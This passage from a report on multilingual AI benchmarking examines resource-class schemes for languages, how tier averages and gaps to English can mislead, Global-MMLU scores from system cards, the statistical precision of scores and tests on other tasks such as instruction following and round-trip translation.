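The larger problem is that the amount of web text counted for a language depends on how the text was filtered. OSCAR, another collection made from Common Crawl, is cleaned more strictly and has 47 megabytes of Afrikaans, 1.3 megabytes of Swahili and 25 kilobytes of Yoruba. CC100-XL has about 3 gigabytes each of Afrikaans and Swahili, and 140 megabytes of Yoruba. For Swahili, the two collections differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Under Adelani's cut-offs, Swahili and Afrikaans would both be in class 3 based on CC100-XL but in class 1 based on OSCAR.

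The stricter figure isn't necessarily right, since heavy filtering can discard good text. The more generous figure is also doubtful, because auditors have found that much of the web text labelled as an African language is of poor quality. Outsiders can't check CC100-XL itself, because its developers haven't released it. Newer public collections make it easier to repeat this sorting of languages, and anyone who does so should name the collection and its version.

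### Eleven dimensions

Keet and Khumalo, who both work in South Africa, think that counting data of any kind misses most of what holds a language back. They describe languages along eleven dimensions. Eight are shortages:

- little written grammar
- very small text collections, or none
- little basic software, such as spellcheckers
- few researchers, companies and teachers who work on the language
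- little funding
- little use in education
- weak government policy
- possibly no dictionary that explains the language's words in the language itself

Well-supported languages have the other three: a choice of computational grammars, large text collections divided by genre, and many competing tools that run on any device.

Keet and Khumalo use these to derive five levels, on which they place 22 languages. The table compares some of their placements with the 2020 classes.

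| Level | Examples, with 2020 class |
|---|---|
| Very low-resourced | Malagasy (1), Sesotho (1) |
| Low-resourced | isiXhosa (2), isiZulu (2), Swahili (2) |
| Resourced | Afrikaans (3), Italian (4), Arabic (5) |
| High-resourced | Dutch (4), German (5), French (5) |
| Very high-resourced | English (5) |

The two orders mostly agree. The main exception is Arabic, which ranks below Dutch here. English has a level to itself, which seems right because it has much more text than any other language.

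Keet and Khumalo's fullest example is isiNdebele, which has about 3.7 million first-language speakers in Zimbabwe and South Africa. Its grammars still rely on two old books about isiZulu. One of its main annotated collections has 41,013 words, and they know of fewer than 100 active researchers. It has monolingual dictionaries but does badly on nearly everything else, so they place it in the lowest level.

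A count of tools can mislead, because a catalogue might list four spellcheckers for isiZulu when a writer could use only one. Developers built spellcheckers for the language in the 2000s but never released them. A later one for OpenOffice stopped working with newer versions of the program. Researchers made another from scratch in 2016, and a different team produced one for Microsoft Office in 2022.

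This is much more useful than a class for planning, because a ministry could see whether isiNdebele needs teachers, money or text. But it has serious drawbacks as a way to group test scores. Keet and Khumalo assigned the levels by their own expert judgement, which they admit is partly opaque, and some of the boundaries are vague, such as how severe a shortage of teachers has to be before it counts. Someone who wanted to add Lao or Quechua would need to know as much about those languages as Keet and Khumalo know about isiNdebele.

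It is also unclear how much the extra dimensions would improve a forecast of model performance. For each of five tasks, Massoud and Ahmadi looked for the weights on six kinds of resources, adding up to 10, that best predicted scores. For question answering, coverage in benchmarks got 5.9 and coverage in models 3.0, while grammars and dictionaries got zero. Grammars got a weight only for labelling parts of speech, at 2.8. A zero weight means that grammars added nothing to the prediction once the other resources were known, and Massoud and Ahmadi point out that they may still be useful. Nobody seems to have run such a test on funding or schooling.

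The results also count against using any single scale, including Massoud and Ahmadi's own, because different tasks depend on different resources. They recommend their combined score as an overview of the world's languages, not as a predictor for a particular task. They also mention a proposal by Coleman and colleagues that, instead of ranking languages, gives each one a short code showing roughly how many speakers, sentences of plain text and translated sentences it has. Such a code would distinguish Gujarati from Gorontalo, though a tester would still have to decide how to group the codes.

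### Languages that are not in a race

Joshi and colleagues describe the classes as positions in a "race", with the Winners in "pole position" and the Hopefuls fighting on with "gasping breath". They meant this as a plea for the neglected languages, but the metaphor suggests that every language has the same goal.

Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, rejects the idea behind the class names without discussing the names themselves. Bird, who works with a Kunwinjku-speaking Aboriginal community in northern Australia, argues that researchers place all languages on a single scale from poor to rich, treat the rich end as normal, and see everything else as a lack of data for them to fix. Bird calls this "poverty-conscious language technology".

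Bird would sort languages by what people use them for. Standardised languages have a fixed spelling, schools and mass media. Local languages are small and mainly spoken, and their speakers normally know other languages. Contact languages, such as Aboriginal English, connect local communities with each other and the outside world. People who use a contact language to deal with outsiders may gain more from software that understands it than from translation into their local language. Bird also quotes a researcher in Canada who found that, apart from the Inuit, the Indigenous communities the team had spoken with showed little interest in machine translation and were more interested in tools for learning and using their ancestral languages.

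For example, a more accurate translation system would not have solved two problems with the Australian government's COVID-19 distancing advice to Yolŋu communities in the north. The advice reached them as an instruction to "stand apart from each other", which made little sense in overcrowded houses. Yolŋu elders also objected that the authorities had bypassed them, and asked to work out the right message together.

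This argument is persuasive for many class 0 languages, where a low score may not measure anything speakers want from a language model. It is much less persuasive for Igbo or Gujarati, which have tens of millions of speakers and established written forms. Bird accepts this distinction and would reserve "under-resourced" for languages that have, or are working towards, a standard written form, such as Irish and Zulu.

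Replacing the class names with numbers would remove the insult, but not the assumption that a higher class is better for everyone. The numbers are harmless as descriptions of data, but they mislead when someone reports a move from class 0 to class 1 as progress for the speakers without asking what they wanted.

### When a fixed list helps

The usual defence of the classes is that a coarse, fixed, public list lets people compare studies. Massoud and Ahmadi, who built a finer measure, acknowledge that the classes provide a common vocabulary.

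Moving a language to another resource class can lower the average scores of both classes even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model scores 40, 50 and 60 in the three class 1 languages of a test, and 70 and 80 in the two class 2 languages. The averages are 50 and 75. If a revised list moves the language with 60 into class 2, the averages drop to 45 and 70. To find out whether models have improved since 2023, it is better to keep an outdated list than to update it halfway through.

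Coarse classes do little harm when the groups being compared differ widely in resources and each has many languages. Misclassifying Cebuano, for example, would hardly affect a comparison between twenty languages in classes 0 and 1 and twenty in classes 4 and 5.

Scores for the same class are not directly comparable across papers when researchers change which languages belong to it. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), a study of how reliably language models check facts in different languages, reports results by the six classes but lists the languages in each class, and any adjustments for particular languages, in its supplementary material. A reader therefore has to check that list against another paper's before comparing their scores.

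Even two studies that use the same class list may not be comparable, because they can test different languages. If one study covers Gujarati and Telugu and another covers Cherokee and Greenlandic, both can correctly report an average for class 1, but readers could learn very little about the two models from the difference between those averages. This problem is especially likely in class 2, which is so small on the 2020 list that a typical benchmark includes only a few of its languages.

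A shared list also doesn't help with questions about things it doesn't measure. Explaining why a model does badly in Somali requires knowing how much Somali text it was trained on, and Somali's class of 1 on the 2020 list is a poor substitute for that figure.

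## Averages over languages and scores by tier

Once a tester has sorted a benchmark's languages into tiers, the same scores can look good or bad depending on which averages the tester publishes.

### Four measures

Suppose a benchmark covers *n* languages, and call a model's accuracy in them *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*ₙ. The all-language average is their mean:

all-language average = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

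A tier average is the same calculation for the languages in one tier. Write *A*₁ for the average of the high tier and *n*₁ for the number of languages in it, and do the same with *A*₂ and *n*₂ for the medium tier and *A*₃ and *n*₃ for the low tier. The scores in the high tier add up to *n*₁*A*₁, and likewise for the others, so:

all-language average = (*n*₁*A*₁ + *n*₂*A*₂ + *n*₃*A*₃) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

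An average over languages weights each tier by the number of its languages in the benchmark, which depends on what the benchmark's makers could get translated. On the 2020 list, 98% of languages are in classes 0 to 2, but fewer than a third of the languages in Global-MMLU are. The weights also don't reflect how many people speak the languages in each tier.

The remaining two measures use the model's English score, *E*, as a baseline:

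gap to English = *s* − *E*

worst-language gap = (lowest of *s*₁ to *s*ₙ) − *E*

Here *s* can be the score in one language or the average score for a tier. The gap is usually negative, but on MILU, a knowledge test in English and ten Indian languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 92.8% in Hindi and 91.7% in English, a gap of +1.1 points.

Adding languages to a benchmark can make the worst-language gap larger but never smaller. A model will therefore tend to have a larger gap on a test in 100 languages than on a test in 14, so comparing the gap across benchmarks makes little sense.

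Some developers also publish the average gap over all languages except English. A reader who has the English score and an all-language average that includes English can work this out already:

average gap = (all-language average − *E*) × *n* / (*n* − 1)

### Rebuilding a published average

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a document of test results, called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May 2026, has a Global-MMLU table with enough detail to check the arithmetic. The table keeps English separate and divides the other 41 languages into three tiers. The weights and error rates below are calculated from Anthropic's figures.

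| Group | Languages | Weight in the average | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 2.4% | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| High-resource | 15 | 35.7% | 91.6% | 8.4% |
| Medium-resource | 14 | 33.3% | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Low-resource | 12 | 28.6% | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| All | 42 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6% |

The last row follows from the others:

(92.9 + 15 × 91.6 + 14 × 91.4 + 12 × 87.4) / 42 = 3,795.3 / 42 = 90.4

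If Anthropic had left out all 12 low-resource languages, the average would have been 2,746.5 / 30, or about 91.6. That is only 1.2 points higher, so someone who saw just the average could hardly tell whether it included those languages.

A single language has little effect on the all-language average. Opus 4.8 scored 82.9% in Igbo, its worst language. If it had known no Igbo and guessed every answer, it would have scored about 25%, and its all-language average would have dropped from 90.4% to 89.0%.

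The mix of languages can matter about as much as the model. Keep the tier averages in the table, but imagine a benchmark with English, 30 high-resource languages, 8 medium and 3 low. The all-language average would be 91.3. With 3 high-resource languages and 30 low, it would be 88.6. (This assumes that the added languages score like those already in their tier.)

The mix of languages may have affected which of two Claude models scored higher on two multilingual tests. MMMLU is OpenAI's set of professional translations of the MMLU exam questions into 14 languages, of which only Swahili and Yoruba are in Anthropic's low tier. Global-MMLU has a larger share of low-resource languages. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) gives that model 89.3% on MMMLU and the older Sonnet 4.5 89.5%. On Global-MMLU, Sonnet 4.6 was ahead by 88.7% to 87.9%. The differences are small, and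 the models may have run with different settings on the two tests, but a developer could have reported either a slight decline or an improvement, depending on which test it chose.

### Error rates

This model gets 7.1% of exam questions wrong in English and 17.1% wrong in Igbo, so someone who asks in Igbo will get a wrong answer 2.4 times as often. The gap looks more modest when the same results are reported as accuracy scores of 92.9% and 82.9%.

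Error rates are more useful than accuracy to a person who relies on the answers, but their ratio can mislead when accuracy is close to 100%, because a small gap can then produce a large ratio. For example, accuracies of 99% and 97% differ by two points, but the second error rate is three times the first. Some errors may also come from the test rather than the model, since Global-MMLU's Igbo questions are unedited machine translations.

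Lucky guesses also shrink the gaps between languages. Corrected for guessing, Opus 4.8's scores are 90.5% in English and 77.2% in Igbo, a gap of 13.3 points instead of 10.0. This correction makes every gap on a four-choice test a third larger.

### Comparing models

Anthropic also ran the test on other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The next table has their results, with three of the low-resource languages listed separately.

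| | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| High-resource | 89.2 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| Medium-resource | 88.2 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Low-resource | 79.2 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 90.3 |
| Igbo | 71.9 | 82.9 | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| Yoruba | 76.9 | 84.4 | 83.8 | 88.4 |
| Kyrgyz | 81.4 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| All languages | 86.1 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
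| Worst-language gap | −19.9 | −10.0 | −9.5 | −6.2 |

Opus 4.8's all-language average is 4.3 points higher than Sonnet 4.6's. Its lead is 1.1 points in English, 2.4 in the high tier, 3.2 in the medium tier and 8.2 in the low tier. In Igbo it is 11.0 points. The 12 low-resource languages account for more than half of the 4.3-point difference, although they have less than a third of the weight in the average. The improvement is largest in the languages where Sonnet 4.6 did badly, which the average alone doesn't show.

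Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have nearly equal all-language averages, at 90.4 and 90.6, and are within 0.1 points of each other in the high and medium tiers. Their low-tier averages differ by 0.9 points, but GPT-5.4 is 3.5 points ahead in Igbo, a low-tier language, which would matter to an Igbo speaker choosing between the two.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 also have nearly the same worst-language gap, but Opus 4.8 does worst in Igbo and GPT-5.4 in Yoruba. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best average in every tier and does worst in Kyrgyz, the only low-resource language in which both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 beat it. A worst-language gap is therefore hard to use unless the developer names the language.

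Tier averages hide differences between languages, as the all-language average does, but on a smaller scale. Opus 4.8's scores in the low tier range from 82.9% in Igbo to 90.9% in Nepali, and this 8-point spread is larger than the tier's gap to English. The tier's seven lowest scores are all in African languages (Igbo, Yoruba, Chichewa, Somali, Malagasy, Shona and Hausa) and average 85.7%. The other five (Kyrgyz, Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Nepali) average 89.7%. No language in the tier scores within half a point of the tier average of 87.4%.

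A tier average can rise while one of its languages gets worse. In Anthropic's February figures, the low-tier average rose from 81.3% for Sonnet 4.5 to 83.8% for Sonnet 4.6. Yoruba gained 7.1 points, but Igbo lost 1.2 and replaced Yoruba as the lowest-scoring language.

Singh and colleagues found the same unevenness in the 14 models they tested for their Global-MMLU paper. On questions that didn't depend on cultural knowledge, the average standard deviation (how far scores typically lie from their mean) was 3.2 points in high-resource languages and 6.4 in low-resource languages. A tier average therefore describes individual languages least well in the low-resource tier, where readers most need it.

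### When English gets worse

A model's gap to English can shrink because its scores in other languages have risen or because its English score has fallen. Both happened to a small extent between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The English score fell from 93.4% to 92.9%, while the average gap narrowed by more, from 3.6 points to 2.6.

About half of that one-point improvement came from the lower English score, and the rest came from a rise in the average over the other 41 languages, from 89.8% to 90.3%. The worst-language gap fell from 12.1 to 10.0 points. The higher Igbo score accounts for 1.6 points of that reduction, and the lower English score accounts for 0.5.

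A developer could narrow the gap between English and other languages by making the model worse in English, without improving it in any other language. Reports should therefore give the scores themselves next to any gap.

### The effect of test settings

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can set the effort that goes into this "thinking". The setting affects scores in some languages more than in others. Anthropic has published two sets of Global-MMLU results for Sonnet 4.6, one in February and one in May.

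| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | May 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 91.8 | 1.1 |
| High-resource | 91.0 | 89.2 | 1.8 |
| Medium-resource | 90.2 | 88.2 | 2.0 |
| Low-resource | 83.8 | 79.2 | 4.6 |
| Igbo | 76.7 | 71.9 | 4.8 |
| All languages | 88.7 | 86.1 | 2.6 |

The February run used the maximum effort setting. The May card doesn't give the setting for Sonnet 4.6, but less thinking is the most likely explanation for the lower scores. In February, Anthropic found that maximum effort raised the model's Global-MMLU score by about 7 points compared with no thinking. The model's score fell four times as much in the low tier as in English.

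Opus 4.8 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 8.2 points in the low tier and 11.0 points in Igbo with the May figures, but by 3.6 and 6.2 points with the February figures for Sonnet 4.6. Much of Opus 4.8's apparent advantage could therefore come from a more generous setting.

Giving every model its highest setting doesn't make the conditions equal. On a sample of 100 English questions, Gemini 3 Pro typically used 1,078 thinking tokens per question, Sonnet 4.6 used 246 and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Testers can report token use with the scores, preferably for each tier, since English questions may need less thinking than Igbo ones.

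### From six classes to three tiers

Singh and colleagues merge the six classes of 2020 into three tiers, following an earlier paper. Classes 4 and 5 are high-resource, class 3 is medium and classes 0 to 2 are low. On the 2020 list, this gives 25 high-resource languages, 28 medium and 2,432 low. They call the grouping "inevitably imperfect" and use it only to summarise their results.

Dividing the tiers between classes 2 and 3 is sensible, since class 3 languages have much more plain text. But the low tier is very broad, ranging from Swahili, which has professional translators and a national press, to 2,191 class 0 languages with almost no digital text. Global-MMLU began as Google Translate output and contains only languages that Google Translate supported, so its low tier samples the better-resourced of the 2,432 low-tier languages.

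Anthropic names no source for its tiers, and they differ from those of Singh and colleagues for six of the 42 languages.

| Language | Singh and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | High | Medium |
| Vietnamese | High | Medium |
| Persian | High | Medium |
| Serbian | High | Medium |
| Korean | Medium | High |
| Telugu | Low | Medium |

Hindi and Vietnamese are in class 4, so the rule puts them in the high tier. Telugu is in class 1 on the 2020 list, so it belongs in the low tier. Singh and colleagues themselves break the rule for Korean, which Joshi and colleagues give as an example of class 4. Anthropic may have had good reasons for its choices, such as data on how much text exists in each language now, but readers can't check those reasons.

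The effect of these differences varies by model. If Opus 4.8's Telugu score is close to its medium-tier average, moving Telugu to the low tier would raise the low-tier average from 87.4% to about 87.7%. For Sonnet 4.6 in the May table, the same move would raise it from 79.2% to about 79.9%. Both changes are small, but Sonnet 4.6's 0.7-point increase is nearly as large as the low-tier difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

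Nobody outside Anthropic can do the calculation exactly, or redo the high and medium tiers at all, because the table has separate scores only for English and the 12 languages that Anthropic considers low-resource.

### How to report scores by tier

The tester should decide which languages belong to each tier, and publish the list, before running the test. Otherwise a tester who sees a poor result in the medium tier can find a reason to move the low-scoring language to a lower tier.

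Next, the tester needs a benchmark with the same questions in every language, such as Global-MMLU rather than INCLUDE. Even then, translation quality can differ between tiers. According to Singh and colleagues' list of translation methods, 8 of the 12 languages in Anthropic's low tier have only machine translations, compared with 5 of 14 in the medium tier and 3 of 15 in the high tier. Bad translations could therefore explain part of the low tier's gap.

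Translation method is unlikely to fully explain the differences in scores. Yoruba has professional translations throughout and is still Opus 4.8's second-worst language, while Nepali has only machine translations and is the best in its tier. Testers can report results separately for human-translated and machine-translated languages within a tier, but the low tier has only two fully human-translated languages, so the comparison there would be weak.

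The tester then averages the scores within each tier, giving each language equal weight. Pooling all the questions in a tier would instead give more weight to languages with more questions. In Global-MMLU, each language has the same number of questions, so the two methods give practically the same result.

A report should state how it scores replies that the marking program can't read. Anthropic excludes these replies, which it describes as a small fraction of the total, and reports accuracy on the rest. If 2% of the Igbo replies were unreadable, counting them as wrong would lower the score from 82.9% to 81.2%. Excluding them is reasonable when the connection to the model failed, but too generous when the model failed to produce an answer in a language it handles badly. Publishing the number of unreadable replies for each language would let readers judge how much excluding them affects the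 scores.

Finally, the tester should publish the score in every language, along with the settings, because readers cannot recover the 42 scores from three tier averages. A 42-row table takes about a page, and readers can use it to regroup the languages by a newer list, compute a speaker-weighted score or look up their own language.

### How precise the scores are

A test is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so its score would have been slightly different with other questions. The *standard error* estimates the typical size of that difference. For a model with accuracy *p* on a test of *q* questions:

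standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *q*)

The true accuracy (the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions) usually lies within two standard errors of the measured accuracy. Global-MMLU has 14,042 questions per language. The table compares a test of that size with one of 100 questions, in percentage points.

| Accuracy | Standard error, 14,042 questions | Standard error, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
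| 92.9% (Opus 4.8 in English) | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 82.9% (Opus 4.8 in Igbo) | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 5.0 |

With 14,042 questions, the plausible range for Igbo is about 82.3% to 83.5%. With the same score on only 100 questions, the range would be about 75% to 90%, which includes the scores of every low-resource language in Anthropic's table except Nepali and Sinhala.

A gap between two languages has its own standard error. When both languages have the same questions, it depends on how often the model answers a question correctly in one language only. Let *b* be the share of questions that it gets right in English but wrong in Igbo, and *c* the share that it gets right in Igbo but wrong in English. Then:

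standard error of the gap = √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *q*)

For Opus 4.8, *b* − *c* is 10.0 percentage points, but Anthropic hasn't published *b* and *c* separately. If the model never gets a question right in Igbo that it gets wrong in English, the standard error is 0.25 points. If its results in the two languages are unrelated, the standard error is 0.38 points. The 10-point gap is far larger than chance would explain in both cases. On a 100-question test, the standard error would be between 3.0 and 4.6 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from very small to nearly 20 points.

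The all-language average is less precise than it would be with 589,764 independent questions, because Global-MMLU repeats the same 14,042 questions in 42 languages. The standard error of an average of about 90% would be 0.04 points if a model's results in different languages were unrelated, and 0.25 points if it got the same questions right and wrong in every language. The actual standard error is between these values, so the 0.2-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 may well be due to chance. Their 3.5-point difference in Igbo is certainly not due to chance, since it is about eight standard errors.

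A tier average also depends on which languages the benchmark includes. If the 12 low-resource languages were a random sample from a larger group, the spread of Opus 4.8's scores would give their average a standard error of 0.7 points. With three languages, it would be about 1.4. Since the 12 are not a random sample, 0.7 points understates how far off 87.4% could be as an estimate for low-resource languages in general.

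### An unstable test in Igbo

Small tests are common in low-resource languages because larger ones often don't exist. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) faced this limitation when they tried to improve small models by replacing words in English training text with their translations. For Igbo, Yoruba, Amharic and Swahili, they used a test of everyday physical reasoning with 100 questions per language. They tested each model repeatedly at checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

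The Igbo score changed by up to 16 points from one checkpoint to the next, the Yoruba score by up to 10, and the Amharic score by up to 6. Scores on German benchmarks changed by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

A model is very unlikely to gain or lose that much Igbo between neighbouring checkpoints. On a 100-question test, each answer is worth one point, and a weak model guesses at many of them. If a model had an even chance on every question and guessed afresh each time, successive scores would typically differ by about 7 points, so occasional swings of 10 or more would be normal.

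The instability also limits what Sedova and colleagues can conclude about these languages. In their main experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the final Igbo scores on this test were 69% after training on Igbo alone, 72% with English text added and 71% with the word replacements. Those differences are far too small to rank the methods when the score can move by 16 points between checkpoints. Averaging over several checkpoints would reduce some of this variation, but it wouldn't make the 100 questions more representative of what people ask in Igbo.

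A larger test doesn't always help. The same researchers also used Global-MMLU, where nearly all scores were between 25% and 28%, close to chance. With 14,042 questions, a score of 26.7% in Igbo is measurably above chance, but a model could get that score by knowing about 2% of the answers and guessing the rest. The researchers concluded that the test couldn't distinguish their methods at this model size.

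Models that think before answering can give different answers to the same question on different runs, which adds another source of variation. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation but can't correct for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.

### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic first reported the gap between English and individual low-resource languages in the Sonnet 4.6 card of February 2026. The card noted that the losses were concentrated in African languages such as Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba. Anthropic has since reported less detail, as the next table shows.

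| System card | Global-MMLU | MILU | INCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Tiers and 12 low-resource languages | Every language | Not included |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Tiers and 12 low-resource languages | One average | One average |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | One average | One average | One average |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still describes Global-MMLU as covering low-resource languages "such as Yoruba, Igbo, and Chichewa", but has no score for any of them. The Global-MMLU average comes from a single run, while the MILU and INCLUDE averages each come from five. In the card's multilingual section, Anthropic doesn't explain the change. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has headings for Global-MMLU and MILU but none for INCLUDE.

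The breakdown by language still seems to matter even as the gaps shrink, because the last published gap for Igbo was 10 points. Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 card that multiple-choice tests may miss fluency, grammar and cultural awareness, and that it was investing in other multilingual tests. Better tests would be welcome, but their results would also need to be broken down by language.

A reader who sees only one average per benchmark can't tell whether Opus 5 is better or worse than Opus 4.8 in Igbo. If the Igbo score had dropped by 10 points and nothing else had changed, the Global-MMLU average would have fallen by 0.24 points, which is small enough to be mistaken for random variation.

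## What scores by tier show for different tasks and models

All of Anthropic's tier scores come from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to name a letter, although most people want a language model to write something for them. Several research groups have compared languages on other tasks, including following instructions, arithmetic, conversation and translation, but they don't all define their tiers the same way.

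### Knowledge and reading

In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam with ten answer options instead of four, so random guessing would score about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions and revised its translations, and an OpenAI model then checked them for serious mistakes. Professional translators rated a sample in 15 of the languages on a scale from 1 to 5. For accuracy, they gave Yoruba 4.06 and Wolof 4.14, while Nepali, Korean and five other languages got at least 4.6. Weaker translations may explain a little of the score gap in Yoruba and Wolof.

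Xuan and colleagues rank their languages by the 2020 classes but report results by region. The tier averages below are calculated from their scores for each language, using the usual grouping of classes into high (4 and 5), medium (3) and low (0 to 2). The seven low-tier languages are Swahili, Zulu, Wolof, Yoruba, Telugu, Marathi and Nepali. The number in a model's name is usually its size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

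| Model | English | High (15 languages) | Medium (6) | Low (7) | Low tier's gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 68.4 | −11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 74.1 | 63.7 | −16.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 80.7 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 62.6 | −18.1 |
| Gemma3-27B | 66.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 43.4 | −23.1 |
| Phi4-14B | 71.5 | 59.0 | 51.8 | 25.9 | −45.6 |

In every model except Phi4-14B, medium-tier scores are within about two points of high-tier scores, and most of the drop is in the low tier. Phi4-14B beats Gemma3-27B by 5 points in English but trails it by more than 17 in the low tier, so someone who chose between them based on English scores would end up with the much worse model for Nepali or Swahili.

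Reasoning before answering helped some models most in their weakest languages. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V3, which answers more directly, scored the same in English, but R1 scored 8.6 points higher in the low-resource tier. With thinking turned on, however, Qwen3-32B fell from 25.7% to 18.8% in Yoruba, even though it rose from 71.8% to 74.9% in English.

Some of the scores in this dataset clearly don't measure language ability. InternLM3-8B scored 0.0% in Czech but between 22% and 29% in Hungarian, Russian, Ukrainian and Serbian. Guessing would have given 10%, so the marking program must have failed to find answers in the Czech replies. Qwen3-32B's score in one well-resourced language moved by 43 points depending on whether the prompt included solved examples. A difference of a few points between two languages in one model is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability,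 though the drop in the low tier is far too large and regular to be explained by problems like these.

Reading comprehension shows a similar drop in smaller models. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) tested six openly available models, the largest of them Mixtral-8x7B, in English, French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Yoruba. It assigned its own resource levels, based on how much of each language Common Crawl contains. On Belebele, the three best models scored between 90% and 93% in English. The six models scored between 41% and 74% in Hindi, and none reached 32% in Yoruba.

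These models could hardly read Yoruba. A score of 32% on this four-option test means that a model could answer about 9% of the questions without guessing, compared with 87% or more for the best models in English.

### Instructions and mathematics

Ojewale and colleagues also built two tests in which the model writes its own answer. The first is a translation of IFEval, a set of English prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as starting or ending the reply with a given phrase. Google Translate made the first version, and at least two native speakers of each language checked it. They dropped some prompts, such as those asking for a reply only in capital letters, because the Arabic and Hindi scripts have no capitals. This left 371 of the 541 English prompts.

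The second test has arithmetic problems made from templates. One template might involve finding the total when somebody buys red and green apples. A program changes the name, colours and numbers and calculates the right answer for each version. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering a published problem. Ojewale and colleagues drew 500 problems per language from 100 templates with 50 versions each.

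The table shows the lowest and highest scores among the six models, in per cent.

| Language | Following instructions | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56–88 | 49–87 |
| French | 36–62 | 39–78 |
| Spanish | 33–57 | 34–82 |
| Arabic | 20–50 | 18–79 |
| Yoruba | 12–23 | 4–14 |

Surprisingly, the models score much lower on instruction following in French and Spanish than in English, although every scheme calls both languages high-resource. Qwen3-8B's scores in the three languages are within 3 points of each other on Belebele but 31 points apart on instruction following. Aya Expanse 32B, which Cohere developed and markets as multilingual, has a gap between these languages of about 6 points on average across the older tests and 26 points on instruction following.

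A tier average would hide this. Part of the loss may come from instructions that are harder to satisfy, or harder for a program to check, in French than in English. Native speakers checked that the translated instructions were valid, but a valid instruction about word endings or letters can still be harder in one language than in the other.

The pattern is different for arithmetic. Qwen3-8B's gap between the three languages was 8.6 points on the template problems and 14.4 points on an older multilingual set with fixed questions. On some templates, certain models scored as well in Arabic and Hindi as in the high-resource languages. A model that can do the sum mostly needs to understand the question. The best models manage this in Arabic, but in Yoruba none of them got more than one problem in seven right.

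### Conversation and round trips

Few programs can judge whether a paragraph of Yoruba is well written. *MUG-Eval* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having two copies of a model communicate in the language being tested. In a version of twenty questions, one copy is given a hidden word, and the other has to pick it from a list of 100 by asking yes-or-no questions. In a reading game, one copy is given a Belebele passage, while the other gets only the question and its four options and must find the answer by asking about the passage. In a programming game, one copy describes a short piece of code, and the other rebuilds the code from that description.

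Software checks whether the copies used the right language and then whether they succeeded. Song and colleagues tested eight models in 30 languages, ten per tier. They took the tiers from a 2024 paper on Aya, a multilingual collection of training examples. The tiers derive from the classes of Joshi and colleagues. The table gives success rates for the high tier, which includes English, and the low tier.

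| Model | Twenty questions | Reading game | Programming game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.6 → 44.8 | 77.3 → 58.8 | 89.0 → 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56.1 → 44.1 | 73.3 → 57.1 | 89.2 → 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53.9 → 11.0 | 76.6 → 36.6 | 87.6 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.5 → 2.6 | 46.5 → 25.2 | 56.3 → 18.9 |

In the reading and programming games, Qwen2.5-72B is about as good as GPT-4o in the high tier but far behind it in the low tier. GPT-4o's medium-tier scores are within about 3.5 points of its high-tier scores in every game, so the large drop is again between the medium and low tiers.

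Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model, has one of the smallest gaps between tiers in twenty questions, at 12 points, because it fails almost everywhere. A gap in percentage points can't be larger than the higher of the two scores. Ranking the models by this gap would put Qwen2.5-7B level with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The same model is on both sides of each conversation, which is a weakness. If it writes Yoruba that a Yoruba speaker would struggle with, its copy may still interpret it correctly. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the games measure whether communication succeeds, not how good the language is.

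*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a related method on newer models. A model translates an English text through four other languages in turn and then back into English. A judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the two English versions and takes off 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, such as an invented passage. A score of 80 or more out of 100 is a pass, and scores can fall below zero.

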